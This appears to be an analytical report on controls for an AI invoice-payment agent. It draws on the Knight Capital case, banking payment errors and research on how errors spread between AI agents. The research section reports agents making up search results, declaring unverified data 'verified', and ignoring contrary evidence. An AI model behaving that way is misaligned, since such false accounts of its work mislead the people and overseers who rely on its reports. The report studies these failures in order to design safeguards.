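Knight restricted the desk's system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. Stopping quotes after a trade was a simple circuit breaker, but it protected only that system. The SEC found that Knight did not broadly consider whether it could block erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them or what had gone wrong. Knight also still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

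### Careless deployment or missing boundary control?

One reading of the case is that Knight was careless with its software. It left dead code in place, moved part of it without retesting, reused an old flag and did not check all eight servers. The other reading is that such mistakes are inevitable, and that Knight's real failing was having no boundary control, an automatic check on orders leaving the firm.

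The SEC made both criticisms. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the findings about testing and deploying code resembled Regulation SCI, a separate set of technology rules the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted. Clearfield and colleagues are closer to the second reading. They describe the original error as small and see such disruptions as a natural result of changes in how stock trading works.

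Better software practice could have prevented the event. A second technician who compared the files on all eight servers would have found the missing code. A retest in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped. If its count had worked, the eighth server would have stopped sending orders once each customer order was filled. Using a new flag instead of the old one would probably have left Power Peg inactive. These measures take little work, and any one of them might have prevented the entire loss, but each addresses only one particular mistake.

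Checking child orders against their parent order before they left Knight would have worked whatever the cause. For each parent order, the control would add the shares already traded to those in child orders still waiting, and block any new child order that took the total above the parent order's size. If a customer wanted 500 shares, and Knight had bought 300 and was waiting for 200, the control would block the next child order. It must count waiting orders because a fast router can send thousands more before the first results come back. Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups did not count them.

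This control would have needed to keep its own count, separate from the router's. Power Peg once had a limit of this kind, but it was part of the router, and a change to the router disabled it. The control would also have needed to run outside the eight servers, because technicians installing it by hand on each one might have missed the same server again.

An automatic capital limit would have been a weaker defence, because it acts only after unwanted positions have built up. A $2 million limit would have stopped the trading almost at once, but a firm-wide limit at a company as large as Knight would have been much higher. At the average rate, Knight would have passed a $100 million limit after about 41 seconds, having lost about $7 million. It would have passed a $1 billion limit after nearly seven minutes, having lost about $70 million.

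The 2011 loss is the best evidence for the second reading. It came from another system and did not involve a missed server, so having a second technician check the SMARS release would not have prevented it. An exit control that compared prices with the market might have stopped both the 2011 quotes, which were based on test data, and some of the worst trades in 2012, but only if the prices were far enough from the market. Comparing order quantities would not have stopped the quotes, because they did not come from customer orders, so Knight needed more than one kind of check even at the boundary.

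Judging the accident this way risks hindsight bias. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), from the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, objects that the SEC's order cannot serve as a post-mortem, in which engineers explain how an accident happened. The SEC was deciding whether Knight had broken a rule about controls, so it looked for missing controls. John Allspaw, who writes the blog, returned to the case in a series of posts about sacrifice decisions, in which people give up something valuable to avoid a greater loss. Allspaw (2019) contrasted Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted its own trading in 2015.

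The objection applies most strongly to what staff did on the day. The SEC did not report how many similar messages staff received on a normal morning, so the 97 e-mails may have been a less obvious warning then than they seem now. Disconnecting SMARS was also a serious step, because the router handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. Staff had to make that decision with an inaccurate monitor and no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. At $10 million a minute, Knight would have lost about $50 million even if staff had decided firmly after five minutes.

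The objection applies less to the missing boundary control. Knight could have anticipated that a router might send too many orders without foreseeing the missed server, and the Market Access Rule already required brokers to block duplicates. Careless deployment triggered the fault that day, but it cost $460 million because the control was missing. The best single safeguard Knight could have added before August 2012 was the comparison at the router's exit, which would have stopped this event almost immediately and also covered faults nobody had imagined.

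### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The invoice process has the same weak point as Knight's. Suppose the agent fails to record that it has paid Marlow Fixings and keeps paying the £18,400 invoice. The purchase order is genuine, each payment instruction has the correct format, and the bank carries out every one. A control just before the bank could add up the payments for each invoice and block any that took the total above the amount owed. It would work whether the cause was a lost record, a timeout or a model error, if it kept its own total and identified the invoice from a record the agent could not change.

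Rolling back an agent carries a similar risk to Knight's rollback. If the company responds to strange payments by restoring last week's version of the agent, it may bring back an older fault. It is safer to cut the agent's connection to the bank before looking for the cause. This may delay some payments to suppliers, but the company can do it without knowing what went wrong.

The comparison with agents is also imperfect because Knight's router ran fixed code. Power Peg failed the same way every time an order activated it, producing about 19,000 trades for each customer order. Almost any automatic limit on volume would have caught that. An agent may handle hundreds of invoices correctly and then choose the wrong supplier once, and a volume limit would not catch that single payment.

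Knight also had an exact record of each customer's order, including the stock and the number of shares, that a program could compare with the trades. The company can check payment amounts in the same way, and payees too if it keeps a reliable list of suppliers' accounts. But an agent's instructions may be much vaguer. If someone tells it to "settle anything urgent", a program can't simply compare its payments with the instruction, because the agent itself decided which invoices were urgent.

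Deterministic code is also easier to diagnose than an agent. Knight's engineers could in principle have sent the same order to a good server and the bad one and compared the results. An agent may handle the same invoice differently from one run to the next, so a successful second attempt does not prove that the fault has gone. Its behaviour can also change without a new release, for example when a supplier's e-mail contains an unusual request. Reviewing each release, which might have saved Knight, is therefore less effective for agents.

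Agents are usually much slower than a trading router. At 100 payments an hour, an invoice agent would take about 15 hours to make 1,500 payments, which is roughly the number of trades Knight made in an average second. The slower pace gives the company more time to step in, but only if someone notices the problem. Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was badly wrong, whereas a few misdirected payments a week might look normal until a supplier complains.

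## How do payments run without a person checking each one, and how has that failed?

Knight had no automatic check at the point where orders left the firm. Banks have such checks, and most payments pass through them without a person reviewing them. Each check compares the instruction with something the bank can look up, such as a template, a list or an earlier payment. The checks cannot establish whether the payer owed the money. Five failures between 2017 and 2026 show how much can go wrong when the one relevant check is missing or runs before the error occurs.

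### From instruction to settlement

The £18,400 payment instruction for the brackets has Marlow Fixings' name but Marlow Fittings' account number. Banks run their checks in different orders, but they would apply roughly the following ones to this instruction.

The bank's software validates the instruction's format. Many payment systems already use ISO 20022, an international standard for financial data, or plan to, according to CPMI's *Moving on up* (2025). An ISO 20022 message has separate fields for the payee's name, the account number, the amount and the currency, so a program can read them reliably. Swift, a cooperative whose network carries payment messages between more than 11,500 banks and other organisations, notes that incomplete or unstructured data leads to manual repair. Format validation stops an instruction with no account number or a nonexistent currency code, but it passes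 the Marlow instruction, just as the company's own format check did.

The software also checks for duplicates by comparing the instruction with recent ones, using either a reference number that should be unique or the payer, payee, amount and date together. The reference check misses a copy with a new reference, just as an idempotency check misses a retry with a new key. Matching on the other details is also unreliable. Marlow Fixings sometimes sends two invoices for £18,400 in one week, so a strict rule would block a payment that the company owes, while a loose one would let real duplicates through. The Marlow instruction passes because no recent instruction matches it.

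The check most likely to catch the error compares the payee's name with the name on the account. In Britain this check is called Confirmation of Payee. The payer's bank sends the payee's name and account number to the bank that holds the account, which replies that they match, nearly match or don't match, or that it cannot tell. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service called verification of payee. "Marlow Fixings" and "Marlow Fittings" would probably produce a near match.

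In both schemes, however, the payer can go ahead despite the warning, and businesses in the European scheme can opt out of the check when they send payments in batches. If the agent takes the difference for a spelling variation and confirms the payment, the bank pays. If the agent had copied the name as well as the number from the wrong supplier record, there would have been no warning, because the service checks only whether the two match.

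Amount limits catch a different mistake, such as an amount with several extra zeros. The company and its bank can cap a single payment, a day's total or the amount one user may send. Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, accepts no payment above £1 million. These limits would not catch the £18,400 payment, because that is an ordinary sum for this company.

The bank also screens names against government sanctions lists of people and organisations that it must not pay. Because names can be spelled in many ways, the software also flags near matches, and staff have to clear the false ones. Swift notes that large numbers of alerts and manual reviews can slow payments. Screening would not block a payment to Marlow Fittings, which sells plumbing parts, because the firm is not on any list.

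Staff correct, release or send back payment instructions in the exception queue. The queue itself doesn't detect errors, and staff who repair an instruction by hand can add new ones. If the agent has confirmed the payee, the Marlow instruction never reaches the queue.

At settlement, the banks pay each other. With an instant payment, Marlow Fittings can usually spend the money within seconds, even though the two banks settle later. The payment system makes sure that the paying bank can cover the amount, but it doesn't stop a wrong payment from settling.

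After that, the company can only ask for a recall. Its bank sends a request to Marlow Fittings' bank, which normally needs its customer's agreement before it returns the money. However, British rules let a payer cancel a future-dated payment until the end of the business day before it is due. If the agent submits an instruction on Monday for payment on Wednesday, the company can still cancel it on Tuesday.

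### What an exception costs

Swift (2025) reports that most cross-border payments on its network run automatically, but gives no exact straight-through rate. Swift's *It’s time to transform exceptions and investigations* (2025) estimates that 1–3% of payments lead to an enquiry. The straight-through rate can't be worked out from that estimate, because staff may repair a payment without an enquiry, and a customer may enquire about a payment that no person touched.

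A payment investigation typically involves five to ten manual steps. A simple domestic case takes three days on average, and a complex cross-border one takes 14. Between 2019 and 2024, the average time to settle a cross-border payment fell from 96 hours to 24, so misdirected money also moves faster. The average time to resolve an investigation stayed at 200 hours.

Swift assumes that each investigation costs $15 to $30 in staff time, and estimates that the industry spends more than $1.6 billion a year on held-up payments. It published these figures to promote its service for handling such cases, and the staff cost leaves out penalties, fees and the cost of borrowing while a payment is stuck. On Swift's figures, 10,000 payments would lead to 100 to 300 investigations, costing at most $9,000 in staff time. Several hundred false alarms would therefore cost less than one unrecovered payment of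 £18,400, provided that suppliers can tolerate the delays.

### A wrong unit at Bithumb

Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, meant to give customers small rewards for taking part in a promotion on 6 February 2026. *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고* (박, 2026) reports that someone entered the reward in bitcoin instead of won, the Korean currency. The exchange credited customers with about 620,000 bitcoins, worth roughly 60 trillion won ($40 billion). If the unit was the only mistake, Bithumb had intended to give away about 620,000 won ($420) in total.

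A format check cannot catch this error, because won and bitcoin are both valid units on an exchange, but other controls could have. Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026) reports that Bithumb's chief executive told a parliamentary committee a system upgrade had left out an earlier requirement for several approvals. The company had also failed to set up a separate account to limit event payouts. It credited almost 15 times the roughly 42,000 bitcoins it held, which was possible because the credits were entries in its own books. This practice drew criticism in The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. When a lawmaker asked whether the system could have credited 10 million bitcoins, the chief executive said that in theory it could.

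The payout went to 249 users at about 7 p.m., and Bithumb halted their trading and withdrawals at 7:40 p.m., according to Report's *South Korea's Bithumb mistakenly sends 620,000 bitcoins to users* (2026). It recovered 99.7% of the coins the same day. By then customers had sold 1,788 bitcoins, which Bithumb replaced from its own holdings. The sales pushed down the price on the exchange, so people outside the promotion also lost money. Bithumb has paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, according to Lee's *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (2026).

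After the incident, South Korea's financial regulator inspected five exchanges and found that most had weak controls on payouts that staff enter by hand (Financial Services Commission, *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges*, 2026). The exchanges must now install software that blocks a payout if its unit or quantity differs from the plan. That check would have stopped the bitcoin credits, whatever their size, provided the plan was in won.

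### Repeated payments at Santander and KfW

On Christmas Day 2021, Santander's British arm sent about 75,000 payments a second time. The duplicates totalled £130 million and went to people and companies that work for or with 2,000 of the bank's business customers, according to Harty (2021), in *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*. Each duplicate had a genuine payee, a correct account number and an ordinary amount, about £1,700 on average, so only a check for duplicates or for an unexpected total could have caught them.

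CTV News reported that Santander blamed a scheduling issue and said it had quickly found and fixed the problem, without giving a time. A scheduling fault could defeat duplicate detection in at least two ways. The second run might give each payment a new reference number, or the check might run before the scheduler, when each payment appears only once.

The duplicates also came out of Santander's own money, so a business that compared its ledger with its bank statement would presumably have seen one payment in each and found nothing wrong. The bank had to recover the money from accounts at many other banks, which Sharecast's *Santander accidentally pays out £130m in Christmas blunder* (2021) also noted as a difficulty. In its statement five days after the error, Santander described the recovery as work for the coming days, so it is unclear how much it eventually got back.

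KfW, Germany's state-owned development bank, made much larger repeated payments on 20 February 2017. According to KfW, an experienced programmer entered a wrong setting in its Swift payment software. Together with a feature of another program, the setting caused a loop that repeatedly sent payments to four banks. Staff had reviewed and released the original payments before they reached this software, so nobody had approved the repeats. The error in Knight's child orders also occurred after the checks.

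KfW did not give an amount, but people familiar with the matter put it at more than €5 billion, according to American Banker's *Bank known for Lehman gaffe transfers $5.4B in error*. KfW maintains that its internal services detected the error immediately and corrected it the same day. But DW's *Germany′s ′dumbest bank′ makes new payment blunder* (2017) cites a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had pointed it out. KfW makes its payments through an account at the Bundesbank, so the central bank could have seen the unusual outflow. If it did notice first, an outside check worked better than KfW's own. The four banks returned all the excess.

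### No ceiling at Paxos

Paxos issues PYUSD, a digital token offered by PayPal and meant to be worth one dollar. Paxos creates tokens when customers deposit dollars and destroys them when customers withdraw. On 15 October 2025, it created 300 trillion tokens by mistake (Bloomberg, *Paxos Mistakenly Issues $300 Trillion of PayPal Stablecoin*, 2025).

Paxos attributed this to a technical error during an internal transfer, in a brief statement that Tom's Hardware reproduced. Falk infers the likely cause in *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted* (the title should say 300 trillion). The blockchain records PYUSD in millionths of a token, so 300 million tokens appear as 300 trillion units. An employee who expected to enter units would type 300 trillion. If the form took whole tokens, it would multiply that number by a million to convert it to units, and so mint 300 trillion tokens. The transactions fit this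 explanation. DL News reports that the same Paxos wallet burned 300 million tokens minutes before the error, and minted 300 million after burning the 300 trillion.

The number was in the correct format, and the wallet had permission to mint. A limit on the amount was the obvious control, but none stopped the transaction. By 20 October, the other four addresses that had ever minted PYUSD had produced about 6.4 billion tokens in total. A cap of 10 billion per transaction would therefore have allowed normal business, and the mistaken mint was 30,000 times that size. Falk suggests limits in the token's own code, extra signatures for large amounts, and a warning when someone tries to mint more tokens than there are dollars in circulation.

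Paxos burned the tokens after about 22 minutes. Nobody can erase a blockchain transaction, so the burn was a compensating transaction that offset the original, and the record still shows both. The tokens never left Paxos's own wallets, so it didn't have to ask anyone to return them.

### Three approvals at Citibank

Three people failed to catch a payment mistake Citibank made in August 2020. The fullest account is in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. On 11 August, the bank intended to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest.

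The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, the $894 million that Revlon still owed, to a "wash account" inside the bank. Flexcube wired all payments out by default. To override that, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", but the employee who entered the transaction filled in only "principal".

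Citibank required a second employee to check the entry and a senior manager to approve it before it went out. Both missed the mistake because they shared the first employee's belief that one field was enough. The error was correlated, so adding a fourth person with the same belief would not have helped. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the second employee clicked "yes".

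Citibank sent out the full $894 million from its own funds along with the interest. The other controls were unlikely to catch the error because each payee was a genuine lender and received exactly what Revlon owed it. Comparing the outgoing payments with the money coming in would have exposed the error, since Revlon had sent only enough for the interest and the bank was paying out more than 100 times as much.

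The second employee found the discrepancy during a routine reconciliation at about nine the next morning, some 15 hours later. The staff at first suspected faulty software, and Citibank did not begin sending recall notices until about 2:25 p.m. Managers acting for around 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten managers representing another 126 lenders refused to return about $500 million.

### How finality decided what came back

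| Case | Where the money or tokens went | Time until the firm noticed or acted | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxos | Its own wallet | 22 minutes | Everything |
| Bithumb | Customers' accounts on its own exchange | 40 minutes | 99.7% of the coins the same day |
| KfW | Four banks | Same day | Everything |
| Citibank | 315 lenders | About 15 hours | $385 million of $894 million, then a lawsuit over the rest |
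| Santander | Recipients of 75,000 payments, at many banks | "Quickly", with no time given | Unclear |

Fast detection helped, but recovery depended more on who held the money. Paxos and Bithumb made their mistakes in ledgers they controlled, so they could reverse most of the damage themselves. KfW's error was about six times as large as Citibank's, but KfW had to persuade only four banks, none of which seems to have claimed a right to the money. KfW fared worse in 2008, when it sent hundreds of millions of euros to Lehman Brothers on the day the American investment bank filed for bankruptcy. A bankrupt recipient cannot simply return money, because its other creditors have claims too.

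Bithumb reversed 99.7% of the credits in less than a day, but it could not simply reverse a credit once a customer had sold the coins and withdrawn the proceeds. In March 2026 it sued four users for a small part of the remaining 0.3%, which it could not otherwise get back. It has won three of the cases. 박 reports that the court will rule on the last and largest, over about 430 million won, on 19 January 2027, almost a year after the mistaken credits.

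Citibank's case shows how finality works when the recipients believe they are entitled to the money. Under New York law, someone who receives a mistaken payment must normally return it, unless they have relied on it so heavily that repayment would be unjust. Under an exception called discharge for value, a creditor may keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did nothing to cause the mistake and did not know about it. Without this exception, creditors could never be sure that a loan repayment was final.

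The trial court applied this exception and ruled in 2021 that the lenders could keep the $500 million, because they were creditors, had received exactly what Revlon owed them and, the court found, had not known of the mistake when the money arrived. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the appeal court overturned that judgment on 8 September 2022 for two reasons, either of which would have been enough.

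One reason was that the lenders had seen so many warning signs that the law treated them as if they had known the payment was a mistake. Revlon appeared to be insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so a sudden repayment in full made little sense. Citibank's notices to the lenders had mentioned only interest. The day after the payment, an employee at one of the managers asked colleagues, "Could this be a mistake?", though she later testified that she had meant the report of the payment, not the payment itself. None of the ten managers contacted Citibank or Revlon to find out.

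The other reason was that the loan was not due for another three years. The appeal court held that the exception covers only a debt that the creditor is entitled to collect at the time of the payment. If Revlon's loan had been due that day and the lenders had seen no warning signs, Citibank would have had a much weaker claim.

The ruling came more than two years after the payment, but it still helped Citibank because the trial court had frozen the disputed money within days, and the lenders later consented to the freeze. Citibank could not rely on Revlon to cover the loss, as Revlon had filed for bankruptcy in June 2022. The case was not unique. Dickinson Law counts five mistaken wire transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars each that became public from 2014 onwards.

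Marlow Fittings would have no such defence under New York's rule, because the company owed it nothing. But because the payment was final, the company would still have to ask for the £18,400 back, wait for an answer and decide whether a lawsuit was worth the cost.

### What changes when an agent writes the instruction

Payment controls rely on someone having already decided correctly whom to pay and how much. In all five failures, that decision was correct. Citibank meant to send only interest, Santander and KfW meant to pay once, Paxos apparently meant to mint 300 million tokens, and Bithumb meant to pay in won. Each error arose between the decision and the payment, so a program that compared the two could have blocked it.

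The agent both decides on the payment and writes the instruction for it. If it has confused the two Marlow firms, its plan and its payment will contain the same wrong account number, so comparing them will not reveal the error. The new Korean rule, which checks a payout against a plan, would fail in the same way if an agent had written the plan. The company needs to check the payment against something the agent did not produce, such as account details that Marlow Fixings has confirmed by phone.

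Warnings cause a related problem. A near match in a name check is useful to a person who knows which firm they mean to pay. The agent believes it has already found the right firm, so it can easily explain the difference. Similarly, Citibank's employee clicked "yes" because the warning fitted a mistaken belief. The company can avoid this by treating anything short of a full match as a failed check and sending the payment to the exception queue, where the agent cannot release it.

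The agent should not be able to repair rejected instructions unsupervised either. Suppose the bank rejects a payment because the account number is one digit short. A clerk would probably check the invoice again. An agent might too, but it might also search the supplier file for a similar number that passes. If that number belongs to a different supplier, the format error has become a semantic error, which the bank cannot catch.

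A short exception queue is also weaker evidence of accurate payments when an agent prepares them instead of a clerk. A careless clerk leaves out fields and mistypes numbers, so visible errors give some warning of hidden ones. Language models rarely make format errors, even when the content is wrong. If the company replaces its clerks with an agent and exceptions fall from 3% to 0.5%, it can conclude that the instructions are better formatted, but not that more of them pay the right supplier.

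When an agent pays the wrong firms, the recovery will probably look more like Santander's than KfW's, with many ordinary sums held by many recipients. Each payment needs its own recall request and the recipient's consent. Cancelling a payment before it goes out is far easier, so the company should have the agent date payments at least two days ahead whenever the invoices allow it, and should use that time to check them.

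## What do experiments show about errors passing between AI agents?

People and fixed programs made the mistakes in the payment cases. To see how AI agents pass on mistakes, researchers study multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and send each other messages. Some read records of failed runs, while others plant an error and follow it from agent to agent. In these experiments, errors often enter early in a run, and later agents seldom remove them. It is less clear how much the arrangement of the agents matters.

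### Errors enter early, and agents ignore evidence against them

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of which had to answer questions by searching the web and using other tools. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure. In the collection that supplied 88 of the runs, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run, so many later steps could build on the mistake.

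In 42% of the runs, the first error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped something it had seen.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs nobody acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent mentioned it and carried on regardless. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified. The invoice agent would make the same kind of mistake if it recorded that the supplier number on the purchase order differed from the one in the supplier file, then paid anyway.

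Agents tried to fix the problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these attempts removed the wrong belief or record. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

These figures come only from failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed and fixed an error would probably have succeeded and stayed out of the sample. The figures therefore don't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, and it is not very surprising that no response in the sample worked. Agents do repair some errors. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the first error after the point that previous human reviewers had marked as the decisive error. In most of these runs, the agents had already repaired the error the reviewers chose.

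Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, annotated the records, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how well it agreed with people reading the same records. The closest substitute is a comparison with the human reviewers' labels for the 88 runs, in which Claude's choice fell within one step of theirs in 59% of cases. Some differences are to be expected, because Claude looked for the first error and the reviewers looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. It is plausible that errors enter early, but the exact figure of 18% depends on one model's annotations.

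Claude also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test this.

A text search of the larger collection, which didn't depend on Claude's judgement, found that a content filter at the model provider had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those runs, the software around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A downstream system could not have told this from a real answer. The invoice company should make sure that a crash between steps 4 and 5 leaves no draft payment that its software might send by default.

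Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the messages between agents. Their annotators read 824 logs and sorted the errors at handoffs:

- 36.8% passed on a wrong fact, format or unit.
- 29.1% left out a detail that the next agent needed.
- 27.3% used a name or label that the next agent took to mean something else.
- 6.8% gave an agent work that it was not suited to do.

Lin and colleagues built an add-on called AgentAsk that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask an agent a short question before the work continues. It raised accuracy by at most 4.69% on five benchmarks and added less than 10% to the cost and time. A question can recover a detail that the sender left out, but it is less likely to help when the sender has a fact wrong.

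### Why later checks find less

Singh and Pawar planted false figures in the output of the first of four agents, changing money amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. Both detectors missed more of these figures in the fourth agent's output than in the first's. The division of work helps explain why. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third turned the results into prose, and the fourth reviewed the text for consistency. Each of the last three saw only the previous agent's text, so none of them could check the filings.

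In one illustration, the first agent reports that Boeing's cost of sales was $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. The second uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise. The third attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and the fourth approves the analysis, calling it well reasoned.

Singh and Pawar describe this as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current state. A false figure begins as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation and then a narrative, and finally becomes invisible when an approved report presents it as a sound conclusion. They used the miss rates of their number-matching program, 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, as the chances that a figure escapes at each handoff.

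A program can easily find an error in a raw number by matching the number against a filing. It has to work backwards through the calculation to find the same error in a growth rate. A sentence about rising costs may round the number or leave it out, and then the program has nothing to match.

However, the 89.3% figure overstates this effect. Singh and Pawar appear to have divided the catches at each handoff by all 346 planted figures, including those no longer in the text. By the third handoff, only about 85 remained, and the program caught about 37 of them, so it missed about 57% of the figures it could have found. The same correction puts the first two miss rates at about 22% and 26%. On this reading, errors are only slightly harder to catch after a calculation than in the raw numbers, and most of the harm comes from turning the results into prose.

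Singh and Pawar also compared checks at every handoff with a single check at the end. Without any check, 60.7% of the false figures survived in the final report. With the check at the end, 58.4% survived, and with checks at every handoff, 16.2% did. They conclude that timing matters more than the choice of tool, but their final check could only detect errors. It couldn't withhold the report, and no agent remained to correct it. A check just before a payment can block the payment, so this experiment doesn't show that final checks are useless. The results support checking a figure before an agent rewrites it. For example, if the invoice agent merged five invoices into one payment, it would be much easier for a program to compare the five amounts before they were merged than to work out afterwards which one was wrong.

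In 87 of 266 cases, the next agent caught the error and dropped the false figure but did not supply the right one. A missing figure is a nuisance in a report but fairly safe in a payment instruction, because a format check will send the incomplete instruction to the exception queue.

Text loses little information when agents pass it on without having to change it. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), strong models relayed texts through six handoffs, and the last version still supported at least 97.3% of the correct answers to questions about the original. The paper attributes larger losses in other experiments to weak models or to agents transforming the content. However, a faithful relay also preserves any false figures in the original.

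AI agents can make mistakes even in simple copying when tables are large. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined a deployed agent that returns tables of flights. In 25 of 943 replies with a table, the agent garbled an identifier in otherwise genuine rows, mostly when the tables were large. Counting the rows would not reveal such an error, just as counting the payments in a batch would not reveal a wrong supplier account number.

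### Error messages that lose their cause

*Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents that search the web themselves with coordinating agents that send another agent to search. When a website refused access to a page, the single agent saw the refusal and could look elsewhere. It answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly. A coordinating agent received only the other agent's final response. It answered 54% of the affected questions correctly when it had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to. Refusals were more common under delegation, and the affected questions may have been harder, so the lost information might not explain the whole gap.

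Error messages also lost information in the personal-assistant system that Wu runs. An evening digest failed two days in a row, and the only alert was a general "bad gateway" message. The digest failed because other jobs had used up the free quota at a backup model provider. The provider's reply included this explanation, but it was lost in three steps that were each reasonable on their own. The first component to receive the reply wrapped it in a more general error, the second did not read the wrapped text, and the third cut the rest down to a code and a short phrase.

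In another failure, an agent finished a task and saved a note about it in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If that file contains any text, the surrounding software instructs the model to send a standard acknowledgement when nothing needs attention. Another component removes these acknowledgements from outgoing messages. As a result, the user received no reply to any message for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed.

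Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks. They stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, and in about 70% of cases someone noticed the problem while reading the system's output. The collection includes only failures that automated checks had missed and somebody later found, so it doesn't show that human readers catch 70% of all errors. Wu also classified the incidents without independent reviewers, with help from the AI model that had helped build the system. Still, the result is a reason for concern about the invoice process, where nobody reads the output out of interest.

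### Damage that builds up in a document

Agents can also pass on errors through a file edited in one session and opened in the next. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and computer code. They asked a model to make an edit, then asked it in a fresh session to reverse the edit. For example, the model would split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference in meaning counts as damage. Each full test had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

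The 19 models damaged half of the content on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, damaged about 25%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models returned almost intact.

About 80% of the damage came from sudden large failures, round trips in which the document lost at least 10 points out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such failure in 62% of its runs, so many of its documents came back in fairly good condition while others were badly damaged. Its average score after the first two edits was still 96.8, so a company that tried the model on a few edits would probably have been satisfied.

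Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Counting the entries in a ledger will reveal a deleted entry but not an altered amount.

Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The tools did not help, and GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. However, the models often used the tools to write files out themselves, which GPT-5.4 did in about half of its tasks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about software that lets an agent change only one field. That design would be better for the supplier file, because an agent updating one supplier's address could not alter another supplier's account number.

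The test is harsher than most office work, and Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes it as an intentional stress test. Each edit reorganises much of the document, and companies rarely split and merge the same ledger ten times. An agent that adds one line a day should do far less damage. But the damage didn't level off when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, so a file that agents rewrite regularly needs a clean copy that they can't edit.

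### Does it matter how the agents are connected?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of agents in 260 experiments on six benchmarks. The simplest was a single agent. In the independent arrangement, several agents worked alone, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. The other three had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results, agents that debated with each other, or both.

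Kim and colleagues' most striking result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimate from the text the agents produce. They do not mean that 17 times or four times as many answers were wrong. The effect on average success rates is much less dramatic.

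| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failed tasks, relative to one agent | Published amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

On average, a group with a coordinator did about as well as one agent. The independent agents did worse, but the design gave them no way to catch each other's errors. The amplification figure had no statistically significant effect on success after the researchers accounted for differences such as efficiency.

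The type of task mattered more. In financial analysis, where agents can research separate topics at the same time, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a planning game where each step depends on the one before, a coordinator lowered it from 57% to 28%. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance when one agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks, and this result held up best in the robustness checks. The invoice process is sequential, and one agent gets most invoices right, so dividing the six steps among six agents would probably do more harm than good. An independent check of the bank account could still help, because it adds information the agent did not have.

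Yu and colleagues tested three models in six arrangements of agents, putting false information into either the input that all the agents shared or the input of one agent. Averaged over the arrangements, shared false information reduced accuracy by 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, while false information given to one agent reduced it by about 2–4 points. If only one agent has a false fact, the others can still work from the true one, but discussion is much less likely to help when all of them have the false one.

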